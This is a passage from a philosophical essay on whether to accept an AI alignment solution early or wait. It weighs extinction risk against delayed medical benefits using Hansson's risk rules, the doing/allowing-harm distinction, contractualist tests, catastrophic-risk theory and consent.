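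Adam Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no convincing moral reason to treat non-reciprocity as decisive. He argues that it is overridden by how far each side could have avoided the risk and by who benefits from the activity. Most people cannot avoid the risk of premature acceptance, while the developer can and also collects much of the early gain, so for them these considerations lead to the same verdict as Fletcher's test. Fletcher and Slavny disagree about someone who creates no risk but stands to benefit a great deal, such as a patient waiting for a cure.

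### A shareholder, a patient and a farmer

Suppose a developer launches a system while its alignment solution still leaves a 1% chance that everyone will die. If the launch succeeds, new treatments will give 200 million patients another 20 years of life each. One of the developer's shareholders will make $1 million. A patient with a fatal disease and two years left to live will have a 10% chance of getting one of the treatments in time. A subsistence farmer with 40 years left to live and no internet access will get nothing.

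| Hansson's rule | Shareholder | Patient | Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The total benefit is greater | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 2. The person's own benefit is greater | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 3. As rule 2, or a shared risk that benefits the person | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 4. A system that works to the person's advantage | Passes | Passes | Depends on what counts as the system |
| 5. A system that also gives the person a fair share | Passes | Passes if they have fair access to treatment | Fails |

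The first rule gives everyone the same verdict because it depends only on totals. The launch would save 198 million patients on average, against 80 million expected deaths, and would also produce a net gain in years of life.

At $10 million per life, the shareholder's risk again costs $100,000, a tenth of the expected profit. The same risk shortens the patient's expected life by about a week, while the chance of treatment adds almost two years. The farmer loses nearly five months of expected life and gains nothing. Permission to build a superintelligence, which the third rule might suggest giving the farmer in return, would be worthless.

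The fourth rule is harder to apply because the result depends on what counts as the system. The farmer's case fails if the system is AI development. It may pass if the system is modern technology as a whole, because vaccines and better seeds have probably been worth more than the dangers that came with them. But vaccines stay just as useful if a developer waits, so past benefits are a poor reason to impose a new risk. It makes more sense to ask whether adding this launch to the system leaves the farmer better off.

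*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses a similar person while examining contractualism, the view that a choice must be justifiable to each person it affects. Jeb is an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. His lifetime chance of being badly injured by falling debris is one in a million, and 10 million people are in the same position, so about ten of them will be badly injured. The subsistence farmer's risk of death is 10,000 times as high as Jeb's risk of injury.

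One person's failure matters for everyone, because the launch, unlike a drug that only the patient takes, exposes all three people at once.

Better sharing of the benefits could change the verdict for the farmer. The launch would pass the second rule if success gave the farmer more than about five months of extra life, or about four and a half years if the risk of extinction were 10%. The farmer would have to be able to rely on the benefit and use it without a hospital nearby, and it would have to be something "small AI" could not provide.

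The verdict for the patient can change too. If the treatments take ten years to reach hospitals, or cost more than the patient can pay, the patient bears the risk without benefiting, and imposing it fails the second rule, as it does for the farmer.

Even if the launch met all five rules for everyone, it might still be premature. Hansson's rules weigh a risk against its benefits but don't mention alternatives, so they could permit a launch when a year's delay would remove most of the danger. Steigleder's requirement that the risk be unavoidable would often fill this gap by ruling out an early launch that is good for the farmer when a later one would be better still. The patient, however, might not live to see the later launch.

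### Is Hansson's test too vague?

Hansson calls the fifth rule a preliminary proposal that needs more detail. He does not say how large a share is fair, or where one social system ends and another begins, so two people could accept the rule and still disagree about every real launch. Steigleder adds that if different kinds of risk can cancel out across a society, somebody has to check that they do. This is difficult, and nobody has added up all the dangers that, for example, farmers and software engineers impose on each other.

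The best reply is that a test can have unclear boundaries and still settle clear cases. Steigleder defends his term "moderate harm" this way, since it plainly includes a small scratch and excludes a broken bone. Similarly, a farmer who bears a 1% risk of death and gains nothing does not have a fair share under any reasonable definition.

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, also makes the approach easier to use. An analyst first identifies who is exposed to the risk, who benefits and who decides, then looks for ethically problematic combinations of these roles, and finally weighs each person's risks and benefits and how they are distributed. In the example, the farmer is exposed without benefiting or deciding, while a founder with a majority of the votes has all three roles. An analyst can establish this much without knowing the probability of a catastrophe,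 which cost-benefit analysis requires even though it looks more precise.

The reply does not settle cases in the middle. Suppose the launch would bring the farmer a cheap malaria cure worth an extra year of life. At a 1% risk of extinction, the farmer's life expectancy would still rise by about seven months, and the shareholder would still make $1 million. The launch would now pass the first four rules, but Hansson gives no way to calculate whether seven months is a fair share.

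## Whether delay harms people or withholds a benefit

Hansson's rules limit the risks that people may impose on one another. But a patient who dies of cancer while developers wait for better evidence already had the cancer, so it is unclear whether the wait imposed anything on them. A delay of several years could lead to as many deaths as a 1% risk of extinction would on average, and someone who only counts deaths would consider the two equally bad. Many philosophers would disagree, because they think killing people is worse than failing to save them.

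Their argument has three premises:

1. Doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing it.
2. Anyone who accepts an alignment solution that fails does harm.
3. Anyone who withholds acceptance from a solution that works only allows harm.

If all three premises are true, accepting a solution too early needs a stronger justification than accepting it too late, even when the expected death tolls are equal. But whether the second and third premises are true depends on who makes the decision.

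### Why doing harm might be worse

*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) argues that people have a stricter duty to avoid injuring others than to aid them. Doctors with a small supply of a drug may use it to save five patients who each need a fifth of it, and let another patient die who needs it all, because they are choosing whom to aid. They may not kill someone to make a serum from the body, even if the serum would save several people, because they would be injuring one person to aid others. Foot thought this held even for the strictest duties to help, since a parent may not commit murder to feed their starving children. So even a developer that owed patients a cure would need some further justification for endangering other people.

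Developers do not want anyone to die, but that makes little difference to Foot's argument. She imagined a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas, but making it will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient who cannot be moved. That patient's death would be a side effect that helps no one. Foot still thought the case was clearly different from sharing out the drug, and that the patient's relatives could probably sue successfully.

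Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended the distinction between doing and allowing harm by appealing to people's rights. He argued that if others could kill someone whenever they stood to gain more than that person would lose, the person would have no real say over their own body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Frances Howard-Snyder objected that many other ways of ranking rights would also give people some say. For example, rights over the upper half of the body could take priority over rights over the lower half.

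Fiona Woollard argues that people's bodies and belongings are truly theirs only if others may neither damage them nor demand their use. This supports both a rule against harming people and a permission to withhold help. But a person's permission to withhold a kidney seems much stronger than a company's permission to withhold an AI system, especially if the system could save millions of people without endangering anyone.

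### Whether premature acceptance kills people

A low probability of catastrophe makes launching a faulty system less dangerous, but does not turn doing harm into allowing it. Someone can kill without making death certain, for example by using a poison that has a 20% chance of failing. A developer therefore cannot deny that a launch counts as killing merely because a catastrophe was unlikely.

A developer whose launch harms people has done that harm even if, as developers also argue, a rival would have launched something similar anyway. In Howard-Snyder's example, a Gestapo officer named Franz tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing, but Franz still killed the prisoner. A rival's recklessness might help to justify a launch that made everyone safer overall, but the developer would still be responsible for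 doing any harm the launch caused.

Quinn thought that a person can do harm through an object that acts for them. In his example, a passenger could stop a train before it hits someone on the track, but lets it continue in order to reach their destination. A developer that keeps a dangerous, misaligned system running for the revenue resembles this passenger, even though the system would choose the actions that kill people. The comparison is open to dispute, and Woollard thinks that how the distinction applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on conventions that do not exist yet.

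The second premise is weaker for a government that approves a faulty solution, because the developer is the one who launches the system. The government only removes an obstacle, which Foot called enabling and treated as a way of allowing harm. That does not excuse the government, since allowing harm can be as bad as causing it when someone has a strict duty to prevent it. Foot pointed out that a parent who lets a child starve may be guilty of murder.

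Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, accuses governments of failing in a duty of this kind. He called it "a total dereliction of duty" to let private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on Earth (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*).

### Withholding help and blocking it

A developer that keeps an unreleased system to itself fits the third premise well. Patients die of diseases the developer did not cause, and would have died of them if the developer had never existed. A government that forbids a willing developer to treat a willing patient is in a different position, because the patient would have received the treatment if the government had done nothing. South Africa's government similarly restricted patients' access to working HIV drugs in the early 2000s.

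In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), the philosopher Jeff McMahan imagined a person jumping from a burning building towards a firefighter's net. The jumper's enemy pulls the net away. The enemy seems to have killed the jumper, even though he didn't push anyone. In another of McMahan's cases, someone learns that their accountant has misunderstood them and is about to give 10% of their income to save lives in a poor village. They phone the accountant and stop the payment. This seems only to withhold help.

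McMahan concluded that a person who removes help merely allows harm if they provided the help themselves and it either needs more from them or has not yet started to work. Otherwise they do harm. The table applies his test to AI.

| Decision | Who provides the help | Is it already working? | Does it need more from the provider? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer never releases its system | The developer | No | Yes | Allows harm |
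| A developer stops running a system that keeps patients alive | The developer | Yes | Yes | Allows harm |
| A developer remotely disables copies that hospitals own and run | The developer | Yes | No | Does harm |
| A government forbids a developer to release its system | The developer | No | Yes | Does harm |

Philosophers disagree about these results. Quinn and Jonathan Bennett count every removal of a safeguard as doing harm, which would change the second result. Samuel Rickless counts such removals as allowing harm and thinks the enemy's malice distorts people's reaction to the burning building. Regulators seldom act from malice, so on his view a ban might only allow harm. Matthew Hanser treats preventing a rescue as a separate category, but considers it worse than allowing harm if the person who blocks the help does not own it. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place it between doing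 harm and allowing it. On most of these views, a ban needs more justification than a developer's own caution.

A ban that developers wanted might be an exception. McMahan accepts that people can act as a team, so a second firefighter may move the first one's net to save five people instead of one. Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to stop racing, but that competitors would overtake any company that stopped alone and investors would remove its chief executive. If he is right, a government that enforced a halt might be helping these companies withhold their own aid. This reasoning would not apply to a developer that objected.

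Bostrom also prefers a voluntary pause by the leading developer to one imposed by governments. A voluntary pause needs no government enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last too long, and a strictly enforced global ban would leave nowhere for development to continue. Such a ban is also harder to justify to patients, because it stops all the other developers they could hope for help from if one refused.

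### Whether the help is the developer's to give

The firefighter's net endangered nobody, but launching an AI might kill people who never wanted it launched. Suppose a man steals medicine from one patient to save another. A guard who stops him prevents a rescue, but the thief had no right to give that medicine away. Similarly, a developer may use its own computers and staff to help patients, but it has no right to risk other people's safety to do so. Timothy Hall argues that the ethics of denying someone a resource depends largely on who has a right to it. Patients may have a claim to treatment, but not to treatment that endangers everyone else.

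One objection is that acceptance is too late only if the solution works, in which case the launch would not have caused the feared catastrophe. But the government did not know the solution worked, just as a bystander who stops a game of Russian roulette does not know whether the gun would have fired.

This defence of a ban holds only while the evidence suggests that a serious danger remains. If a government keeps the ban after researchers have shown that the solution works, it becomes much more like the enemy who removes the net. The defence also gives no reason to ban narrower medical systems that endanger nobody.

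### Russian roulette, surgery and the ward

Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote in 2023 that developing superintelligence would be like playing Russian roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber". They think nobody can control a superintelligence, because people would have to explain and predict its decisions, then check that their explanations and predictions were correct. They add that there is no hurry to build one. Bostrom thinks his comparison to risky surgery for a heart patient fits better, because without superintelligence people will die anyway.

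Part of this disagreement is about the size of the risk. A surgeon should not perform an operation that almost always kills, unless the patient has almost nothing to lose. But the two comparisons also differ in who bears the risk and who benefits.

| | Who could die | Who could benefit | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian roulette on a stranger | The stranger | Only the player | The stranger is safe |
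| Surgery on a willing patient | The patient | The patient | The patient dies soon |
| Launching superintelligence | Everyone | Some people, perhaps everyone | Some people die soon, others decades later |

The roulette comparison leaves out the sick people who might benefit, and the surgery comparison leaves out the people who would face the risk for someone else's sake. A different medical case includes both groups. One of the 100 patients on a ward will die tonight unless a surgeon performs a procedure that has a 1% chance of releasing a gas that kills all 100. If the gas isn't released, that patient will recover.

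The expected number of deaths is one whether or not the surgeon operates, but few people would consider the two choices equally acceptable. The other 99 patients came to the hospital for their own treatment, and the operation would expose each of them to a 1% risk of death for a stranger's benefit. If another doctor locked the operating theatre to protect them, most people would not say that doctor had killed the dying patient, even though the patient had agreed to the operation.

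Bostrom could reply that everyone on the ward is dying too, only more slowly. A case Foot discussed helps test this reply. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping his companions inside as floodwater rises, and they can escape only by blowing him up with dynamite. In one version his head is inside the cave, so he will drown with the others if they do nothing, and Foot thought it reasonable to save those who could be saved. In another version his head is outside and rescuers will free him in time, which makes killing him much harder to justify.

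Bostrom's remark that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" likens all of humanity to the man whose head is inside the cave, who will die whatever the others do. The comparison is roughly right for a patient with a few weeks to live. A healthy child may have 70 years left, and may also live to see a safer launch.

The ward looks more like Bostrom's surgery if the procedure would also cure the other 99 patients of diseases that would kill them within a year. Each would then face a 1% risk in exchange for a large benefit, although the surgeon should still ask them first. A patient with only a broken arm would gain nothing and could reasonably refuse. Humanity includes people in both situations, and none of them can opt out of the risk from AI.

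### Does the distinction matter when millions could die?

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, so most of them deny that doing harm is worse in itself than allowing it. Rachels defended this view in *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979) and acknowledged that it was radical. In his best-known example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him drown, yet he seems just as bad as Smith.

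Quinn replied that blame depends largely on motive and expected harm. Two unjustified acts can therefore be equally bad even if one kind of act is usually harder to justify. The police, for instance, need less justification than other citizens to enter a home without permission, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a burglar's.

Another objection is that people's reactions depend on how a choice is described. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatment plans for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the researchers described the results as lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same results as deaths, 78% preferred the gamble. People might likewise judge a delay more harshly if told that it causes deaths than if told that it postpones a cure.

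Frances Kamm answers that the distinction does not depend on the difference between losses and missed gains. A driver may not run over a healthy person to get five other healthy people to hospital before poisonous snakes reach their town, even though all six stand to lose their lives.

Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that the distinction between doing and allowing harm would require people to be as passive as possible, because almost anything they do could have unforeseeable harmful effects in the distant future. Their actions could equally have good effects, but in Mogensen and MacAskill's view, doing good lacks the special moral significance of doing harm (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). Whatever the right answer for unforeseeable effects, developers have already foreseen that a poorly aligned system could cause a catastrophe.

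McMahan himself doubted that the distinction could matter so much. Discussing a case of killing one person to save two, McMahan (1993) asked whether the way someone acts on a single occasion could really matter more than the entire extra life lost. The doubt is stronger when a delay could lead to tens of millions of deaths, and Foot left open what people may do when a great many lives are at stake.

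When the numbers are equal, however, the distinction between doing and allowing harm can decide the matter, because it doesn't have to outweigh any additional lives. Kamm imagines a runaway trolley heading towards five people, and a bystander who could turn it onto a track with five others. It seems clear that the bystander must not turn the trolley, though either choice would be permissible if doing and allowing harm were morally the same.

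When the numbers differ, the result depends on how much more doing harm counts. Suppose a decision-maker may cause one death only to prevent at least *w* others. Accepting an alignment solution then requires

*p* > *wE* / (*wE* + *L*).

If failure would kill 8 billion people and delay would lead to 80 million deaths, a consequentialist who counts only these deaths sets *w* at 1 and accepts a risk of failure of up to about 1%. If *w* is 5, so that one death from failure counts as much as five from delay, the limit is about 0.2%. If *w* is 10, it is about 0.1%. Few defenders of the distinction between harming people and withholding a benefit would use the same *w* in every case. For example, many people think a bystander may turn a trolley away from five people and towards one, but don't think the hospital in Foot's example may make a gas that saves five patients and kills another.

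Someone who rejects the distinction between harming people and withholding a benefit need not favor an early launch. A consequentialist who counts the loss of future generations may set *E* so high that even a tiny risk of extinction is unacceptable.

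## Justifying the choice to each person affected

Contractualists, unlike consequentialists, do not let many small gains add up to outweigh one person's disaster. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. People who reject a principle must object on their own behalf, and they can't strengthen their case by pointing to how many others would object.

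Almost every principle burdens somebody, so a burden alone does not make an objection reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that a reasonable person withdraws an objection once they see that every alternative would burden someone else more. Contractualists therefore compare individual complaints in pairs and choose the option whose strongest complaint is weaker than that of any alternative.

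In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician named Jones is trapped in a television transmitter room and is receiving very painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for several minutes. If enough millions of people are watching, their total annoyance might exceed Jones's pain, but Scanlon thinks we must rescue him because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

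### Prospects or outcomes

Jones's pain is certain, but when people face only a chance of harm, contractualists disagree about how to measure their complaints. Ex ante contractualists measure a person's complaint by their prospects before anyone knows the outcome, while ex post contractualists measure it by what the person ends up suffering.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains the dispute with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which a virus will kill a million children unless doctors give all of them one of three vaccines.

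| Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|
| Paralysing | Every child survives but permanently loses the use of one leg |
| Random | Each child has a separate 0.1% chance of dying and otherwise stays healthy |
| Selective | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 children whom doctors can already name die |

Ex post contractualists choose the paralysing vaccine because about 1,000 children will die if doctors use the random one, and a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than a child left with a paralysed leg. Frick, who defends the ex ante reading, chooses the random vaccine because each child can complain only of a 0.1% risk of death. He ranks the selective vaccine last because it is certain to kill particular children.

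Frick asks what doctors would do if they were treating only one child, Ann. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The random vaccine then gives her an average of 9.99, and the paralysing one gives her 8. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the random vaccine, and the same reasoning applies to every other child. If a child died, the doctors could still tell the parents that they had done what was best for that child on the evidence they had.

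Defenders of the ex post reading reply that doctors who treat a million children know that some of them will die, while doctors who treat only Ann have no such knowledge. But their view brings back the paralysis problem, because even careful driving will eventually kill a pedestrian who would have been better off if nobody had driven. Scanlon favoured the ex post reading in 1998 but later moved away from it, and most contractualists now prefer the ex ante reading or a mixture of the two.

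The ex ante reading has its own difficulty, which Rüger illustrates with a villain who puts 26 hostages in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-thick glass. A bystander must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose glass will crack and disfigure the people inside, reducing each person's wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander refuses to choose, everyone dies. When everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that the bystander should save her.

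If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which, each hostage's expected wellbeing is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante reading, the bystander should now let Zeta die. Rüger sees no reason why it should matter whether the boxes are transparent.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, tries to keep the ex ante reading without this result. He bases complaints on facts that are already settled, even if nobody knows them. Suppose a dust cloud over California will kill the one resident with a particular gene. That person faces certain death and has a full complaint, even though each of the 40 million residents seems to face only a tiny risk. If a truly random roulette wheel will instead pick the victim later, nobody yet faces certain death, so each resident has only a tiny complaint. On this view, Zeta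 keeps her full complaint when the boxes are opaque.

### One decision, three tests

Suppose accepting an alignment solution now carries a 1% chance that everyone will die, and waiting five years reduces this to 0.2%. A patient who will die during the wait has a 10% chance of gaining 30 years if people accept the solution now. A healthy person has 40 years left and gains nothing from early acceptance.

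On the ex ante reading, the patient's complaint against waiting is 10% of 30 years, or 3 years. The healthy person's complaint against accepting is the extra 0.8% risk times 40 years, or 0.32 years (about four months). The patient's complaint is stronger, so people should accept the solution now.

The simplest ex post test compares the largest loss that any one person could suffer under each choice. The healthy person could lose 40 years if people accept the solution now, and the patient could lose 30 if they wait, so by this test people should wait.

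The total loss is also smaller with waiting. If accepting the solution early takes an average of 0.32 years from each of 8 billion people, the total loss is 2.56 billion years. About 300 million people will die during the five-year wait, and if early acceptance saved 10% of them for 30 years each, it would gain 0.9 billion years.

The table also shows what happens if the risk is 20% now and 5% after the wait.

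| Test | Loss from waiting | Loss from accepting at 1% instead of 0.2% | Better choice | Loss from accepting at 20% instead of 5% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, strongest complaint | 3 years | 0.32 years | Accept | 6 years | Wait |
| Ex post, largest single loss | 30 years | 40 years | Wait | 40 years | Wait |
| Total for everyone | 0.9 billion years | 2.56 billion years | Wait | 48 billion years | Wait |

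The ex ante test favours waiting only if the wait reduces the risk by more than 7.5 percentage points. Under the test based on the total, a reduction of 0.28 points is enough. When the reduction is between those figures, people who agree about all the facts will still disagree about what to do if they use different tests.

Frick's argument about Ann cannot settle this disagreement. As Endörfer notes, Frick breaks a choice for a million children into a million identical gambles, which is impossible when people face different risks. A developer who accepts the solution now can tell the patient that this was the best choice for them, but cannot say the same to the healthy person.

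### Does the number of people matter?

The ex ante result would be the same if there were only one patient, so people would accept an extra 0.8% risk of extinction, or 64 million expected deaths, to give that patient a 10% chance of 30 more years. Hardly anyone would think this reasonable.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities accepts a milder result of this kind in *If contractualism, then AMF*. In its example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. A rescuer can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Ex ante contractualists should probably help Amy, even though helping the others would prevent two deaths on average and helping her only half a death.

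John's *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (2014) is about the conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John finds that ex ante contractualism fits people's intuitions in many such cases, but perhaps not all. Barbara Fried goes further in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011), arguing that any workable rule for everyday risks must sometimes let small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one.

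Some contractualists therefore allow weaker complaints to add up, provided they are not trivial compared with the strongest one. Rethink Priorities accepts, for example, that 1,000 people who each have a 49% chance of dying can outweigh one person with a 50% chance. In the alignment example, the healthy person's complaint is about a ninth as strong as the patient's. Nobody has a precise rule for how strong a complaint must be to count, but if this one is strong enough, 8 billion such complaints easily outweigh those of the patients, and people should wait.

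### Why the patient's chance is 10%

On Steuwer's view, the answer also depends on what the patient's 10% chance represents. If one patient in ten has a form of the disease that a new drug would cure, those patients have a complaint of almost 30 years against waiting, even if no doctor can yet identify them. That is stronger than the healthy person's complaint of 6 years in the riskier example, so people should accept the solution even at a 20% risk. If the 10% is instead the chance that researchers will find the drug in time, and this depends on real luck, each patient's complaint remains 3 years.

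A different weakness of the simple ex post test is that it ignores probability. It would treat a 40-year loss the same way even if the chance of extinction were one in a billion. Waiting can also end in extinction, in which case the healthy person would lose 35 years instead of 40, so the test favours waiting by only five years.

Steuwer argues that ex post contractualists should reduce a complaint when the harm is unlikely. They can take the worst-off person in each possible outcome, whoever that turns out to be, and multiply that person's loss by its probability. Extinction kills everyone, so the worst-off person's complaint against accepting is again 0.32 years. But if 300 million patients have independent chances of a cure, accepting will almost certainly save some of them, so the worst-off patient's complaint against waiting is nearly 30 years.

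This version of the ex post test favours accepting even in the riskier example, where the complaints are about 24 years and 6 years. The ex post reading therefore supports waiting only if unlikely losses count in full, a rule few people could follow in practice.

### A danger that everyone shares

When the risk is extinction, everyone faces the same chance of being killed, and either everyone survives or nobody does. The benefits of taking the risk may still be unfairly shared, but nobody can complain that others faced less danger, or that they died while others lived.

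In another of Steuwer's examples, such a risk easily passes a contractualist test. To stop a deadly disease, a government must release either a hazard that will cause a man in Florida to lose his leg or a gas with a 1 in 40 million chance of killing all 40 million Californians. The expected number of deaths from the gas is one, the same as from a roulette wheel that is certain to kill one random Californian. But each Californian's complaint about the gas is tiny on either reading, so a contractualist who refuses to add complaints together must choose the gas.

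Steuwer thinks this undermines one of the main arguments for the ex post reading. Its defenders accuse ex ante contractualists of neglecting statistical victims, but these defenders also neglect such victims when everyone shares the same fate.

The gas adds what economists who study public safety call catastrophic risk. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* describes Ralph Keeney's 1980 definition, on which a small chance of many deaths is more catastrophic than a larger chance of fewer deaths if the expected number of deaths is the same. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is thus more catastrophic than one certain death. People's reactions often fit this definition. Austria held two days of national mourning after a train accident at Kaprun killed 155 people, but few people would call the country's 552 road deaths in 2010 a catastrophe.

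Keeney also showed that making risks more equal makes them more catastrophic. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* points out that his proof assumes each person's risk is independent of everyone else's. The two-person arrangements below, which all lead to one death on average, show why this assumption matters.

| Arrangement | Each person's risk | Chance that nobody dies | Chance that one dies | Chance that both die |
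|---|---|---|---|---|
| A particular person dies | 100% and 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A separate coin flip for each person | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| One coin flip decides who dies | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| One coin flip decides whether both die | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Replacing a chosen victim with two separate coin flips is fairer, but it creates a chance that both people die, as Keeney's result predicts. Letting one coin decide who dies is just as fair and creates no such chance. A failed superintelligence resembles the last row of the table, where the risks are equal but the danger is as concentrated as possible.

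### What is lost when everyone dies together

It is not obvious why deaths would be worse when they happen together. Steuwer argues that a death is just as bad for the person who dies, however many others die too. If so, anything that makes a catastrophe worse than the same number of separate deaths must lie outside those individual losses. One possibility, which Stefánsson mentions, is that very large losses can destabilise the society that survivors depend on.

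People may also care about who dies with them. In *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity*, Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2008) argue that an earlier way of comparing risks wrongly excluded this concern. The concern can favor either shared or separate fates. Soldiers might prefer to go on patrol together and risk dying together, while a dying parent may be comforted that their children will live.

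Extinction would take away everything that people hope to leave behind. Contractualists find it hard to count the loss of future generations, because if everyone dies, no future person will exist who could reasonably object. They can respond that contractualism covers only what people owe to each other, which leaves room for other moral reasons to prevent extinction.

People alive today can also object on their own behalf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that their reasons can go beyond their own wellbeing, so a parent might object to losing the whole family, or a scientist to the end of science. In the 1% risk example, these reasons would tip the ex ante test towards waiting if the healthy person considered extinction more than about nine times as bad as their own death, as some parents probably would.

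### Sure help for the poor

Rethink Priorities uses the ex ante reading to argue that donors should generally fund the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which provides malaria nets, over work on preventing extinction. Rethink Priorities asks readers to imagine justifying a different choice to a desperately poor person whose child may die as a result.

The argument compares how much each option does for one person. People often assume that a project to prevent extinction might reduce the risk by 1 in 10,000. For someone with 40 years left, this adds about a day and a half of expected life. A child has a stronger claim to a bed net if the net reduces the child's chance of dying by more than 1 in 10,000. Contractualists do not add up the day and a half across 8 billion people.

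Future people add little to the other side because each possible person is very unlikely ever to exist. Based on the post's figures, one couple's sperm and eggs could combine in about 700 quadrillion ways.

Rethink Priorities concedes that the result reverses if extinction from AI is likely enough and people can do enough to prevent it, though it doubts that most people should hold such views. But someone who believes there is a 10% risk, and that a safety programme could remove a tenth of it, thinks the programme would reduce every living person's risk by one percentage point, 100 times the reduction in the original comparison. In the alignment example, waiting five years reduces the risk by 0.8 points, which is 80 times the reduction in the original comparison.

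The argument is also about how to spend money, and people can wait for a better alignment solution while buying as many nets as before. The argument therefore gives little support to accepting a solution early for the sake of the poor.

### Whose attitude to risk should count?

The calculations so far treat a 10% chance of 30 years as worth exactly 3 years. Many people would disagree, and Jonker (2020) argues in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics* that they can reasonably do so. Suppose a rescuer can reach a choking person by kicking down a neighbour's door or by blowing it open, which is easier but has a small chance of burning the house down. Even if the expected loss to the neighbour is the same, the neighbour may care far more about the risk to the house than about the damage to the door, and the rescuer should take that into account.

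The issue matters most when rich institutions take risks on behalf of poor people. Poor people often have no insurance, and a single bad harvest or illness can keep a family poor for years. Jonker proposes that decision-makers avoid exposing vulnerable people to losses when another option has the same expected benefit and a less harmful worst case. He calls this the Vulnerability Veto.

Jonker bases his argument on what a loss does to poor people and on how hard it is for outsiders to learn what risks they would choose. He finds too little evidence to say that people in developing countries are more averse to risk than people elsewhere.

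The danger of lasting poverty applies most clearly to AI disasters that people survive, such as a pandemic or the collapse of a food supply. Extinction would leave nobody in poverty, so a broader principle from the philosopher Lara Buchak is more useful in that case. She recommends caution whenever a decision-maker cannot find out how the people affected feel about risk.

One simple way to model caution is to square the probability of the better outcome, so that a 90% chance of success counts as 81%. Under the launch-or-never rule, a cautious person with 40 years left who would gain another 20 from a successful launch should then accept a risk *x* only when

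(1 − *x*)<sup>2</sup> × 60 > 40.

Caution lowers the highest acceptable risk from 33% to 18%. If success would instead give the person 1,400 years, caution lowers it only from 97% to 83%, so it makes less difference when the possible gain is enormous. The formula treats the 40 years as certain, but a poor person may die much sooner without the launch. A cautious person should worry about that risk too.

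Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch. The Vulnerability Veto does not directly contradict him, because it applies only when other things are equal, so a large enough expected benefit can still justify a gamble. It also depends on what counts as a loss. Poor people lose if a launch goes wrong and leaves them worse off than they are today, but they also lose if developers wait, when the comparison is with the lives a working system could give them. Caution favours waiting more clearly when the comparison is with their lives today.

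According to Jonker, outsiders should rely on caution only when the people at risk cannot take part in the decision or their answers would be unreliable. A worker competing for a factory job may claim to accept dangers they would refuse if they had other ways to earn a living. A poor community seeking money from an aid agency has a similar reason to seem more willing to take risks than it is.

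## Consent and compensation

The simplest way to find out whether people accept a risk is to ask them. The reckless taxi driver in Häggström's example at least asks the passengers before trying to jump the bridge. If they all agreed, the jump would be foolish but would not wrong them, whereas jumping without asking would wrong them even if the car landed safely. Payment can also make a risk permissible, provided it leaves the people at risk no worse off. Both methods are much harder to apply to superintelligence, because all 8 billion people would be exposed to the risk and none of them could opt out.

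### Why medical consent does not scale

A patient with no medical training can veto a treatment that many expert physicians recommend (*Informed Consent*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This is practical because the treatment mostly affects the patient. *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) identifies scale as one of the most prominent differences between medicine and other technology, since a treatment typically involves only one patient.

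If everyone had a veto over launching superintelligence, one refusal would stop it. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* warns that such a rule would create a "society of stalemates", in which a few objectors could block even a factory that everyone else needs. This is a form of the paralysis problem, for which Steigleder cites a 1985 essay by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, among other works. Removing the veto avoids the stalemate, but Hansson, whom Häggström quotes, thinks the result should not be called informed consent, because people can no longer opt out.

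A defender of vetoes could limit them to risks of extinction, so that they wouldn't block factories or cars. One person could still deny dying patients access to superintelligence forever, however strong the evidence for the alignment solution became. Patients could also demand a veto over delay. If everyone could veto both launching and waiting, both would be forbidden, although one of them has to happen. A veto rule is therefore workable only if waiting needs nobody's consent. People who think delay merely withholds a benefit can accept this more easily than people who think it does harm.

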